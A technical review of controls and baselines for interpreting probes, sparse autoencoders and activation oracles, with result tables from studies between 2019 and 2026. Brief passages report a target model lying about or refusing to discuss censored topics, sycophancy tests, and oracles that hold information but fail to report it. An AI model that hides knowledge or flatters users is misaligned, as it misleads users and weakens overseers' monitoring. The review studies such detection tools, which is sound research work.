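A decoder's accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how well it would do if there were nothing to find. Two controls estimate this baseline. One replaces the correct labels with random ones, and the other replaces the target model with an untrained network. Both became common in research on grammar probes around 2018 and 2019, and Barez and colleagues still recommend them for probing studies. Both are much less informative when the decoder already contains a lot of knowledge about the world.

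### A random label for every word

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests how much of a task a probe can learn by itself. Its *control task* gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it occurs. The real labels in the main experiment are 45 parts of speech. "Run" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but if its random label is "adverb", the control task treats it as an adverb in every sentence. Hewitt and Liang draw each label about as often as it occurs in the real data, so guessing the most common label works about equally well in both tasks.

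The target model can't have learned the random labels, because they have nothing to do with its training. A probe can still solve the task by identifying which word an activation came from and memorising that word's label. The label for "cat" gives no information about the label for "dog", so the probe can only guess the labels of words missing from its own training data. This limits the score of even a perfect memoriser.

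*Selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, the task of finding the word that each word depends on. The correct answer is a position in the sentence, and sentences differ in length, so Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random rule instead of a label. Depending on its rule, a word always points to itself, always to the first word of the sentence, or always to the last.

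They ran both tasks on activations from the first layer of ELMo, using a standard corpus of English sentences with hand-made grammatical labels. For parts of speech, they compared a linear probe with probes that had one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. Dependency edges involve pairs of words, so the simplest probe for them is bilinear. It scores a pair by combining the two activations through a matrix of learned weights.

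| Task | Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | Two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

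For parts of speech, adding a hidden layer to the probe raises accuracy by a tenth of a point on the real task and by more than 21 points on the random labels. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the small gain on the real task may come from the probe's extra power. The linear probe also memorises, getting 71.2% of the random labels right. For dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer was slightly more accurate on the random rules than on the real grammar, so its selectivity is negative.

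The control shows how much a probe could have memorised, not how much it did memorise on the real task, so selectivity doesn't measure how much of the accuracy came from the representation. With a selectivity of 4.5, the probe may still have used grammatical information in the activations for some of the other 92.8 points. Comparing selectivity between tasks is also risky, because memorising one of three rules for each word is probably easier than memorising one of 45 labels.

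The probes' mistakes show more directly what the multilayer probe's extra power does. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the corpus labels "Systems" as a singular proper noun. The multilayer probe often labeled such words as plural proper nouns, while the linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the multilayer probe picked up one sign that the word was plural and another that it was a proper noun, then combined them itself to produce the wrong label. But the multilayer probe was also better than the linear probe at telling nouns from adjectives in phrases like "rental equipment".

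### Smaller probes

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make the probes more selective. For parts of speech, shrinking them drastically worked best. Cutting the probe with one hidden layer from 1,000 hidden units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the real task only from 97.3% to 97.2%, but lowered its control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%. Its selectivity therefore rose from 4.5 to 16.6. A similar restriction on a linear probe's weight matrix raised its selectivity from 26.0 to 33.0. Ten dimensions are apparently enough to distinguish parts of speech but too few for a good lookup table of the whole vocabulary.

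Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, is the usual remedy for an overpowered probe, but it did much less. It slightly lowered the selectivity of both multilayer probes for parts of speech. Training on fewer sentences improved selectivity for parts of speech, since a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than a list of exceptions, but it badly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. For dependency edges, a penalty on large weights worked better. It raised the selectivity of the probe with one hidden layer from −0.7 to 6.2 and lowered its accuracy by 1.8 points.

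These results support restricting probes, but not using only the simplest ones. After Hewitt and Liang tuned every probe for selectivity, the best multilayer probe still found more dependency edges than the bilinear probe (92.8% versus 91.0%). Hewitt and Liang conclude that some information about sentence structure in ELMo isn't available to a bilinear probe. A researcher who insisted on maximum selectivity would miss that information.

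### Layers with similar accuracy

Several earlier studies had found that probes label parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, which suggested that the first layer represents them better. Hewitt and Liang found the same small difference with a linear probe, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity was higher for the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0.

Their explanation is that a word's identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the input. A probe that recognises the word can often be right by giving its usual part of speech. In the second layer the word is harder to recognise, but the probe does almost as well. This makes it more likely that the second layer represents the part of speech itself. We still can't conclude that the second layer is better overall, because selectivity depends both on how well a layer supports the real task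 and on how hard it is to identify the word from that layer.

### Untrained networks

The other control applies the probe to an untrained version of the target model. Because its weights are random, anything the probe decodes must come from the input text, the network's design or the probe itself. A probe can still learn to recognise words in such a network, because random weights scramble a word's vector in the same way every time the word occurs, so the result still identifies the word.

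In 2018, Zhang and Bowman showed that untrained networks can be a strong baseline. According to Hewitt and Liang's summary, part-of-speech probes were almost as accurate on untrained recurrent networks as on trained ones, and the trained networks had a clear advantage only when the probes had less training data. Probes trained to identify nearby words did best on the untrained networks. Zhang and Bowman concluded from this that the trained networks' advantage on grammar was due to linguistic properties rather than better memory for words.

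Hewitt and Liang combined the two controls by measuring selectivity on an untrained recurrent network. This baseline is only partly random, because the network received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. Each control accuracy below is the linear probe's reported accuracy minus its reported selectivity.

| Activations | Part of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
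| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

ELMo's second layer beats the untrained network by only 0.3 points on the real task, and loses by 0.1 with a multilayer probe. But probes score more than ten points lower on random labels when they use the second layer instead of the untrained network, so they probably rely less on recognising words there. Real-task accuracy alone could make the layer seem not worth interpreting, and detecting this difference requires both controls.

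Untrained networks have since caused problems for methods that use a language model to write the labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions from a list of many thousands. Researchers hope that each direction, called a *latent*, corresponds to a concept. They usually give a language model passages in which the latent is active and ask it for a description. They then score the description by how well a language model can use it to judge which words in other passages activate the latent. A high score supposedly shows that the autoencoder found something interpretable.

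Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this procedure to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained autoencoders on the trained models, on models at the start of training and on models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. In many settings, the scores were similar for trained and random models, and in the largest model they overlapped. In a further control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. The scores fell to near chance only in this control.

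That last result suggests an explanation for the scores on random models. Latents in those models tended to respond to one token or a handful of tokens, which made them easy to describe accurately. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. The average score didn't reflect this difference because a true description of a single word counts as much as one of an abstract idea. The descriptions of the random models may therefore have been true, but they described regularities in the input that would have been there without any training.

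Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't establish that autoencoders learn something extra from trained models, and they leave open whether they do. Earlier studies did find differences in simpler cases. A 2023 study found that these scores separated trained from random transformers with one layer, and a 2024 study of chess-playing transformers extracted much more meaningful structure from trained ones. Heap and colleagues also found that the gap was larger in their smallest models and narrowed as the models grew.

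In a later test, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised the decoder instead. They trained autoencoders on real language models while holding parts of each autoencoder at or near random values. These versions scored about as well as fully trained ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing the model's behaviour. This suggests that the usual scores don't depend much on learning the right directions. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four standard designs recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. Both studies give reason to compare a score with a random baseline before using it to support a claim about what a decoder found.

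### The objection from prompting

Controls with random labels and controls with untrained networks can also give contradictory results. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found this in *Probing via Prompting*, where they replaced the probe with a prompt. They gave GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, a sentence followed by a word from it, and had the model predict a symbol for that word's part of speech. They kept GPT-2's weights fixed and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors, placed before the sentence in place of written instructions.

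They expected the prompt to add little of its own, and compared it with two ordinary probes on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

| Method | Real labels, trained (%) | Random labels, trained (%) | Selectivity, trained | Real labels, random weights (%) | Random labels, random weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 19.80 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| Multilayer probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 24.43 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
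| Linear probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 40.81 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

In the comparison with random weights, the prompt appears to supply the least content of its own. Its accuracy is 13.14%, barely above the 12.58% from always choosing the most common label, while both probes do far better. The ranking is reversed on the control task with trained GPT-2, where the prompt got 74.48% of the random labels right and had the lowest selectivity of the three methods.

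Li, Cotterell and Sachan respond by questioning whether the control task isolates the probe's own contribution. If it did, they argue, a probe should do about equally well on random labels whatever network it reads. But all three methods did much worse on these labels when GPT-2's weights were random, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

The argument is sound, but it is less damaging to Hewitt and Liang than it seems, because they too treated control accuracy as depending on both the probe and the representation. They had already explained the difference between ELMo's layers by how easily a probe can recognise words in each. The argument does rule out treating control accuracy as a measure of the probe's capacity alone.

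In the prompting method, GPT-2 is both the target model and the decoder. Randomising its weights destroys both, so the method's low score with random weights doesn't show that the decoder contributes little when it is intact. Li, Cotterell and Sachan suggest that noise in the random network may make it harder for the prefix to learn the task. They also acknowledge that the prefix learns some things on its own, such as which label is most common. A fairer test of a language model as a decoder would randomise the target model and leave the decoder intact.

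### Why random labels miss a verbalizer's knowledge

Random-label controls measure how much a probe can memorise from the labelled examples. They don't measure how much a verbalizer relies on facts it already encodes, because those facts are very useful for predicting correct labels but useless for predicting random ones.

Suppose that an activation encodes only the identity of a country, and a frozen verbalizer has to name the capital. It identifies the country, retrieves the capital from its own weights and is right 95% of the time. For the control, a researcher shuffles the capitals among 200 countries. The verbalizer can't learn the new pairs, so it gets about 0.5% right, and its selectivity is more than 94 points. That is nearly three times the highest figure Hewitt and Liang report for any probe, even though every capital came from the verbalizer. Adding world knowledge to a decoder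 can therefore raise its selectivity, even though that knowledge makes the decoder more able to supply the answer itself.

Random labels still have a narrower use when researchers train the verbalizer. Barez and colleagues warn that a verbalizer trained on too few or too similar examples, as can happen with LatentQA's method, may memorise superficial matches between activations and explanations. Training a second copy on activations randomly paired with explanations would show how much it can memorise. Applying this control to free text takes some care, though, because Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that it's less clear how to extend them even to properties of whole sentences.

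An untrained target model would be a more relevant control for verbalizers, provided the researcher keeps the verbalizer's knowledge intact and trains it to read the random network's activations. Those activations may still identify the words of the input. If the verbalizer answered questions as well from these activations as from the trained target's, its answers wouldn't require anything the target had learned. This control would catch verbalizers that reconstruct the input text (text inversion) and infer answers from their own knowledge, which Barez and colleagues describe as a severe and common failure in existing verbalizers. It wouldn't separate the contribution of the text from that of the verbalizer's prior knowledge, which researchers can test more directly by withholding the activations.

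### Controls for position

The 2019 method remains useful for linear probes, and recent work has adapted it to new confounders. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) record an activation at every token of a language model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its answer. They then run the same question with an instruction to answer immediately, and replace the activation at the end of the prompt with one from the chain. They label the inserted activation "recovering" if the model now answers correctly and "failed" if it does not.

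Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to predict this label from the activation alone, one for each of 25 tasks on two open models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen recovering activation a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes averaged 0.836 on LLaMA and 0.796 on Qwen, which suggests that an activation contains information about whether it can help the model answer.

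However, activations from early in the chain recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could simply work out the position and predict that position's usual success rate. Mehrafarin and Konstas built two controls to test this. The *origin control* gives every activation at a given position the same random label, while keeping the task's overall success rate. It works like Hewitt and Liang's control task, with positions in place of words. The *within-position control* shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the questions labeled as recovering there are random.

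The within-position shuffle measures how much of the real score position can explain, while the origin control measures how well a probe can memorise arbitrary facts about positions. For example, suppose that among ten chains, six activations recover at the fifth token but only one at the hundredth. A probe that knows only the position scores 0.77 on the real labels. It also scores 0.77 after the shuffle, because each position keeps its success rate, so its selectivity is zero. If the origin control labels every activation at the fifth token "failed" and every one at the hundredth "recovering", the same kind of probe can learn the labels perfectly and score 1.0, which gives a selectivity of −0.23.

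| Model | Real labels | Origin control | Selectivity against it | Within-position control | Selectivity against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The probes could recover some information about position, but the success rate at each position explains little of their performance. Selectivity against the within-position control was positive for all 50 probes, but the weakest, the Qwen probe on causal judgement questions, hardly worked, with an AUROC of 0.524 and a selectivity of 0.042.

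The right control also depends on the claim. Mehrafarin and Konstas tested whether a probe trained on one task works on another. The origin control is useless for this test because it assigns arbitrary labels to positions separately in each task, so learning one task's labels can't help with another's. The within-position control still makes sense, because later positions might have lower success rates in both tasks. Probes trained on its shuffled labels transferred at close to chance, 0.518 on LLaMA, compared with 0.663 for the real probes.

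Neither control rules out every shortcut. Some questions may be easy enough that activations throughout their chains recover the answer, and a probe could learn to recognise signs of an easy question. Mehrafarin and Konstas test each probe on questions it was not trained on, which prevents it from memorising individual questions but not from learning what easy ones have in common. The within-position shuffle breaks the link between questions and labels, so anything the probe gains from this shortcut still counts towards its advantage over the control. To exclude that gain, a researcher would have to shuffle the labels within each question, which would preserve the question's success rate and change only the positions of its recovering activations.

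## Baselines that withhold the activations

Removing the activations is a simple way to test how much of an answer a verbalizer supplies by itself. If it answers just as well without them, its correct answers are weak evidence about the target model.

Researchers run this test in two ways. In a *question-only baseline*, the decoder receives only the question, so its score measures how well it can do from the question's wording and its own prior. In a *text baseline*, the decoder also receives the target model's input text, so its score includes anything a well-informed reader could infer from that text. A verbalizer could achieve as much by text inversion.

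Suppose the target model is given a sentence about Japan, and the question is which currency the country uses. A decoder given only the question can only guess a common currency such as the dollar, while one that also gets the text answers "yen" from what it learned in training. A verbalizer that receives the activations and outputs "yen" therefore beats the question-only baseline but only ties the text baseline. It would have to beat the text baseline to show that the activations add something to the text, a comparison that conditional V-information formalizes.

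### Six fact-extraction tasks

Li and colleagues ran the text baseline on six tasks that earlier papers had used to show that verbalizers work. Each item has a subject, a relation and an object, such as United States, currency and dollar. The target model reads text containing the subject, and the decoder has to name the object.

The study tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 8B, using each as both target model and decoder. It compared a verbalizer trained with LatentQA's method, Patchscopes, and the ordinary model given the input text and the question but no activations. An answer counted as correct if the object appeared within the first 20 tokens. Scores for the verbalizer and Patchscopes are averaged over layers 1 to 15 of the target model.

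| Task | Llama: trained verbalizer | Llama: Patchscopes | Llama: text only | Ministral: trained verbalizer | Ministral: Patchscopes | Ministral: text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| Food and country | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
| Athlete and position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
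| Product and company | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| Star and constellation | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

On average, the trained verbalizer tied with the text baseline on Llama and lost to it on Ministral. It beat the baseline on both athlete tasks with Llama, but with Ministral it was only slightly ahead on positions and was behind on sports. The Llama advantage could be a sign of privileged information, but a simpler explanation is that LatentQA trains the verbalizer to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary model may not reach its answer within the 20-token limit.

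Patchscopes did much worse, even though its scoring rule accepts a correct answer from any insertion layer. When Li and colleagues limited Patchscopes to one source layer and one insertion layer on Llama, its average score fell to about 0.10. Its scores were also unstable. Running the same evaluation in sequence rather than in parallel on separate processors raised the Llama average from 0.38 to 0.49, so small differences between Patchscopes scores are hard to interpret.

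### Rebuilding the text first

The text baseline shows that the input text is enough for these tasks, but a verbalizer never receives that text. Text inversion explains the verbalizer's score only if the activations preserve enough of the text to answer the questions. To test this, Li and colleagues trained an *inverter*, a model that rebuilds the input text from activations, on 8.8 million passages from a search dataset. An ordinary copy of Llama then answered the questions from the rebuilt text, without access to the activations.

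The inverter was nearly perfect when it received the layer-15 activations from every position. Its average BLEU score, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 100, was above 95 for both Llama and Ministral. With only one activation, as in Patchscopes, the best inverter for Llama scored 13. It usually got the sentence's structure right but often missed the important words.

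| Task (Llama) | Trained verbalizer, layer 15 | Text rebuilt from all activations | Patchscopes | Text rebuilt from one activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country and currency | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Food and country | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Athlete and position | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Athlete and sport | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Product and company | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
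| Star and constellation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.05 |

Answers based on text rebuilt from all the activations were about as good as the trained verbalizer's on most tasks. Li and colleagues write that the rebuilt text always does better when both methods use layer 15, but in their results the verbalizer does better on the two athlete tasks. The case against Patchscopes is weaker, since text rebuilt from one activation matched it on only about half of the tasks. In principle, rebuilt text could also contain privileged information if the inverter wrote down something the target model had computed. Li and colleagues consider this unlikely because they trained the inverter to reproduce the input exactly.

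These experiments show that we can't use the six tasks to determine where a verbalizer's answers come from, because a verbalizer would score about the same whether it read a currency the model had retrieved or recovered only the word "Japan".

These baselines don't show that the verbalizer ignored the activations, since it had no other way to learn which country the text was about. Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. It averaged only about 0.08 on the six tasks, compared with 0.68 when given the text. Ministral evidently needed activations it could read, in addition to the question and its own factual knowledge.

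A tie with the text baseline doesn't establish that the target model failed to retrieve the fact. The baseline is a copy of the target model, so we should expect a tie even if the verbalizer accurately reports what the target retrieved. A verbalizer that beats a strong text baseline gives us evidence of privileged information, but a tie doesn't show whether the verbalizer has any. Finding out requires questions that can't be answered from the text or the decoder's own knowledge, which is why Li and colleagues also built PersonaQA, a dataset about invented people.

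### An oracle that did better with nothing to read

Fact-extraction tasks are easy to score, but most people want verbalizers for other purposes. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tests Karvonen and colleagues' oracles on problems closer to safety work, mainly with the open model Qwen 3 32B as the target.

Qwen knows facts about subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government but often lies about them or refuses to discuss them. In one test, Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was hiding information about Falun Gong, Tiananmen or the Uyghurs. The oracle detected the censorship in 5 of 9 attempts with activations and in 7 of 9 without them. An ordinary copy of Qwen that read only the transcript detected it in 5 of 9.

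The nine attempts show that the oracle could give the right answer without activations, but they are far too few to show that the activations did harm. The oracle started as a copy of Qwen, so it already knew the censored facts, and a question about hidden information on organ harvesting suggests its own answer. The proper question-only baseline is the trained oracle without activations. Ordinary Qwen would be a poor substitute if, as Jakkli and colleagues think, training the oracle also weakened Qwen's habit of censorship, because the training itself would then have changed the decoder's prior.

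A larger test used *backtracking*, where a model working through a problem stops and reconsiders. Jakkli and colleagues collected 2,300 such moments, choosing ones where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. They gave the oracle activations from a few tokens around each moment and asked what the model was uncertain about, what it was missing and what alternatives it was considering. About 10% of the answers were specific and correct. They discarded the cases where a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text alone, which left about 5%.

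Many of the other answers were too vague to be wrong. In a separate set of 77 readings from problems in several fields, a language-model judge classed 49.4% of the oracle's responses as generic. "The model is uncertain about its calculations" fits almost any arithmetic problem, so an oracle could learn to produce it without using the activations. Specific answers were sometimes absurd. For a problem about ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle reported that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid.

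### How much text the baseline receives

In some tests, the oracles did beat a text baseline. Jakkli and colleagues gave an oracle four possible reasons for each of 15 backtracking moments, and it chose correctly 66% of the time, against 47% for a language model that read the same tokens. The gap is about three questions. The oracle was also better at predicting the tokens before and after a passage. For the preceding tokens, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.45, against 0.20 for the language model.

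These baselines were weak because the language model received only the words at the chosen positions, often little more than "Wait", while the activations at those positions also contain information about earlier text. An oracle that recovers the preceding words has read input text from the activations. This result is therefore evidence against the idea that the oracle relies only on its prior, but it is not evidence of privileged information.

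In the backtracking test, a language model given only the tokens at the reading position answered none of 181 cases correctly. It answered 51 correctly when it also had the user's prompt. A baseline meant to rule out text inversion should therefore receive everything the target model had read up to that position.

Jakkli and colleagues also found a case in which the oracle reported privileged information, which was in the activations but not in the text. They added a vector associated with pirates to the target model's activations, at first so weakly that the model's reply about its day hardly changed. A language model given the reply detected nothing unusual, but the oracle reported thoughts of the sea and a cheerful, mischievous mood. This kind of information is unusually easy to read, because the experimenters had added the same vector throughout. Jakkli and colleagues suggest that oracles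 may do well on specially fine-tuned models for a similar reason.

### Questions that the text shouldn't answer

*Building Better Activation Oracles* introduced AObench, an evaluation suite for oracles, in June 2026 in response to the problems that Jakkli and colleagues found. Most of its 11 parts are designed to make text inversion useless. In one, the oracle has to find a secret word that the target model avoids saying. In another, it has to predict how the model would answer a multiple-choice question if someone interrupted the model partway through its reasoning.

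The training data follows the same principle. A language model splits a target model's written reasoning at some point and writes a question about what comes after. The question is meant to be hard to answer from the text before the split but plausibly answerable from the activations over that text. Switching from LatentQA's questions to these raised an oracle's average score on AObench from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With the other training changes, the score reached 0.435.

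AObench can't guarantee that a high score reflects privileged information, because a question that is hard to answer from the text may still be answerable. The paper's own checks gave mixed results. On backtracking, an oracle for the small model Qwen3-8B averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness when it read only the final activation. It matched a text baseline at about 20 activations and passed it at 50, with a score of 2.10. The baseline had the full text, so this result is more persuasive than a win over a baseline that saw only a few isolated tokens.

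The oracle had been trained extensively to answer such questions, though, and the text baseline had not. A fairer comparison would train a copy of the model on the same questions but give it the earlier text instead of activations. *Building Better Activation Oracles* mentions one early attempt at this, in which the two performed similarly, but does not treat the result as strong evidence. It adds that if the two performed similarly on every task, oracles would be no better than a text reader for monitoring, though they could still show whether a particular activation contains some information.

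The comparison can also miss real effects if it looks only at the words of an answer. Oracles built on Qwen tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions regardless of the activations they are given. On a test of whether the target model was being sycophantic, or adjusting its answer to please the user, one oracle's accuracy was 0.50, no better than guessing. But it tended to give "Yes" a higher probability when the target was sycophantic, and its AUROC was 0.83. As with the four kings, the activations shifted the decoder's probabilities without changing its answer. Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUROC of only 0.60 for sycophancy, on 20 prompts, so a habit of saying "No" may not explain the whole difference between the two results.

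### Same text, different state

Another way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the target model's state. A decoder that relies on the text or its prior will give the same answer in both states.

Jakkli and colleagues wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with one complete problem and one missing a vital fact. They picked 54 neutral fragments from the model's reasoning about the complete problems, such as "That means we only need to", and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete ones. The oracle therefore read activations over identical words in both conditions, but in one of them the problem couldn't be solved. Its answer was the same in both conditions for 53 of the 54 fragments. When nothing was missing, 59% of its answers still said that information was missing, and none of its answers named the missing fact.

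This is good evidence that the oracle's verdicts didn't track the target model's situation. It's less clear that the error came from the oracle, because the model may not represent the missing fact while it processes a few neutral words. If a probe could tell the two conditions apart from the same activations, that would show the oracle missed information that was there. The yes-or-no format may also have hidden a difference in the oracle's probabilities.

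AObench includes a similar test, "Not Just Reading Tokens", which takes the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answer changes meaningfully. Passing shows that the oracle uses more than the local words. But the contexts are different texts, and the activations carry traces of them. In a related experiment, Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases so that the model backtracked for a new reason. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight cases, and in all eight it repeated a keyword from just before the position it was reading.

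Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) closed this gap in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* by making the whole text identical. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play the secret-word guessing game, giving each copy one of five secret words, such as "moon". In their *same-text condition*, the user asks every copy for a hint and the experimenters force the same neutral reply, such as "I understand." The oracle then reads activations over that reply and must name the word. The copies differ only in their weights, so text inversion can't identify the word.

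An oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B still recovered the secret words well from copies that had learned to give hints, though it did worse on copies that had learned to refuse. This is much better evidence of privileged information than any score on the six fact tasks. It shows that the activations contained readable information about the word, but not whether the model was using the word as it processed "I understand."

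Bersia and Gaintseva also include an *off-topic condition*, in which the user asks something unrelated, such as 15 times 27. They describe it as a floor, because an oracle that still names the secret word must be guessing or making it up. But elsewhere they use the same condition to test whether fine-tuning leaves a lasting trace of the word, and for that test naming the word would be a success.

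Linear probes identified the secret word from off-topic activations with at least 98% accuracy, so those activations probably carry a trace of the word, which would make them unsuitable as a baseline without that information. However, the same fine-tuned copies appeared in the probes' training and test data, so the probes may have learned to recognise each copy rather than its word. Activations from the original model, which has no secret word, would be a safer baseline. If an oracle answers "moon" as often when it reads the original model as when it reads the copy whose secret word is "moon", the answer comes from the oracle's prior.

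Their main finding is that an oracle that scores no better than its floor may still be reading activations that contain the answer. They trained further oracles on activations from the fine-tuned copies, expecting each to specialize in its own copy's word. For copies that had learned only the game and gave hints, the original oracle named the word 94% of the time, oracles trained on a different word 71%, and oracles trained on the same word only 35%. Probes could still find the word in the internal states of the same-word oracles, so these oracles had picked up the information and failed to report it. They weren't visibly unsure either. In one same-text example, such an oracle gave its first choice a probability of 0.85 and the correct word 0.00.

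### Reading first, answering later

Most verbalizers receive the activation and the question together, which makes their mistakes hard to trace. When an answer is wrong, the activation may have lacked the information, or the decoder may have read it correctly and then answered badly. The question can also prompt the decoder to invent something. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) proposes AVPO, which separates reading the activation from answering the question, much as Li and colleagues did in their inversion experiment.

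AVPO's inverter receives the activation of a text's last token and rebuilds the text without seeing any question. A separate language model then answers questions from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can check whether that text supports the answers.

The inverter first learns to reproduce the original text word for word. Further training then teaches it which content matters. For each activation it writes eight candidate texts, and each candidate receives a score:

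score = 0.35 × gist + 0.35 × detail + 0.30 × anchor

The gist and detail terms measure how well a language model can answer one general and one specific question from the candidate. The anchor term measures how well the candidate's names and numbers match those in the original, so it penalises invented ones. Training makes the best candidate more likely and the worst one less likely, and the whole process can repeat for several rounds. Training only on the best candidates hardly helped, so the contrast with bad ones seems to matter.

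Zhao and colleagues tested AVPO on six kinds of short text, including news, scientific writing and user requests. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target model, AVPO beat the strongest earlier method by up to 17.1 percentage points on gist, using Qwen3-4B as the inverter, and by up to 9.3 on detail, using Llama itself. Before the extra training, both inverters did worse than the best verbalizers that answer questions directly.

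Along with the improvement, the share of rebuilt texts that were highly repetitive rose from less than 1% to 28% after four rounds with Llama as the inverter. The same language model also scored gist and detail in both training and the main evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect what that model tends to score highly.

### Decoder size and invented details

Larger inverters recovered more from the same activations. After one round of the extra training, the average of the gist and detail scores for Llama's activations was 0.41 with a 0.6-billion-parameter inverter, 0.47 with 4 billion and 0.51 with 8 billion. A 24-billion-parameter inverter scored higher still. After more rounds, however, the 4-billion-parameter inverter finished slightly ahead of the 8-billion one, at 0.62 against 0.61.

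As with *Rep2Text*, some of this improvement may come from guessing the missing text better rather than reading the activations better. But the inverters almost never produced the same text for two different inputs, so they cannot have ignored the activations entirely.

Zhao and colleagues did include a baseline without activations in two further tests, one on harmful requests and one on summaries of patients' notes. The baseline measures how well the question-answering model does with no text, and a matching ceiling measures how well it does with the original text.

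| Question | No text | AVPO after four rounds | Three other trained verbalizers | Original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent of the request | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.99 |
| Category of harm | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.57–0.63 | 0.85 |
| Main medical complaint | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.46–0.52 | 0.99 |
| A further medical finding | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.01–0.04 | 1.00 |
| Patient's age, within two years | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.32–0.39 | 1.00 |
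| Patient's sex | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name, correct | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01–0.09 | 1.00 |
| Patient's name, invented | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.00 |

On the category of harm, AVPO's 0.78 is most of the way from the guessing baseline to the ceiling. But its 0.70 for the patient's sex is the same score the question-answering model gets by guessing. The activations did contain the patient's sex, since the other verbalizers almost always got it right, as did AVPO's inverter before the extra training (0.96). The extra training apparently taught the inverter to leave that detail out.

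However, this baseline removes only the question-answering model's prior and doesn't show how much content the inverter supplied itself. To measure that, a researcher could give the inverter an activation from an unrelated text and see how many questions the question-answering model still answered correctly from the inverter's output.

The clearest difference is in how often the verbalizers invented names. When asked for a patient's name, the others made one up at least 87% of the time, while AVPO did so 10% of the time. AVPO was no better at finding the real name and usually left it out. Most of the difference probably comes from separating reading from answering, because AVPO's rate was already 6% before the extra training. The inverter never sees the question, so nothing prompts it to produce a name.

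The rest of the text can be unreliable even when few names are invented. One original text described a patient who had trouble sleeping after her son's death, and AVPO's inverter, before the extra training, gave her a two-year history of difficulty swallowing. It also turned a question about a newly discovered herb into one about a supplement called NeuroBoost. AVPO makes such confabulations in the rebuilt text easier to find, since a user can see which sentence an answer came from, but checking that sentence still requires the original text.

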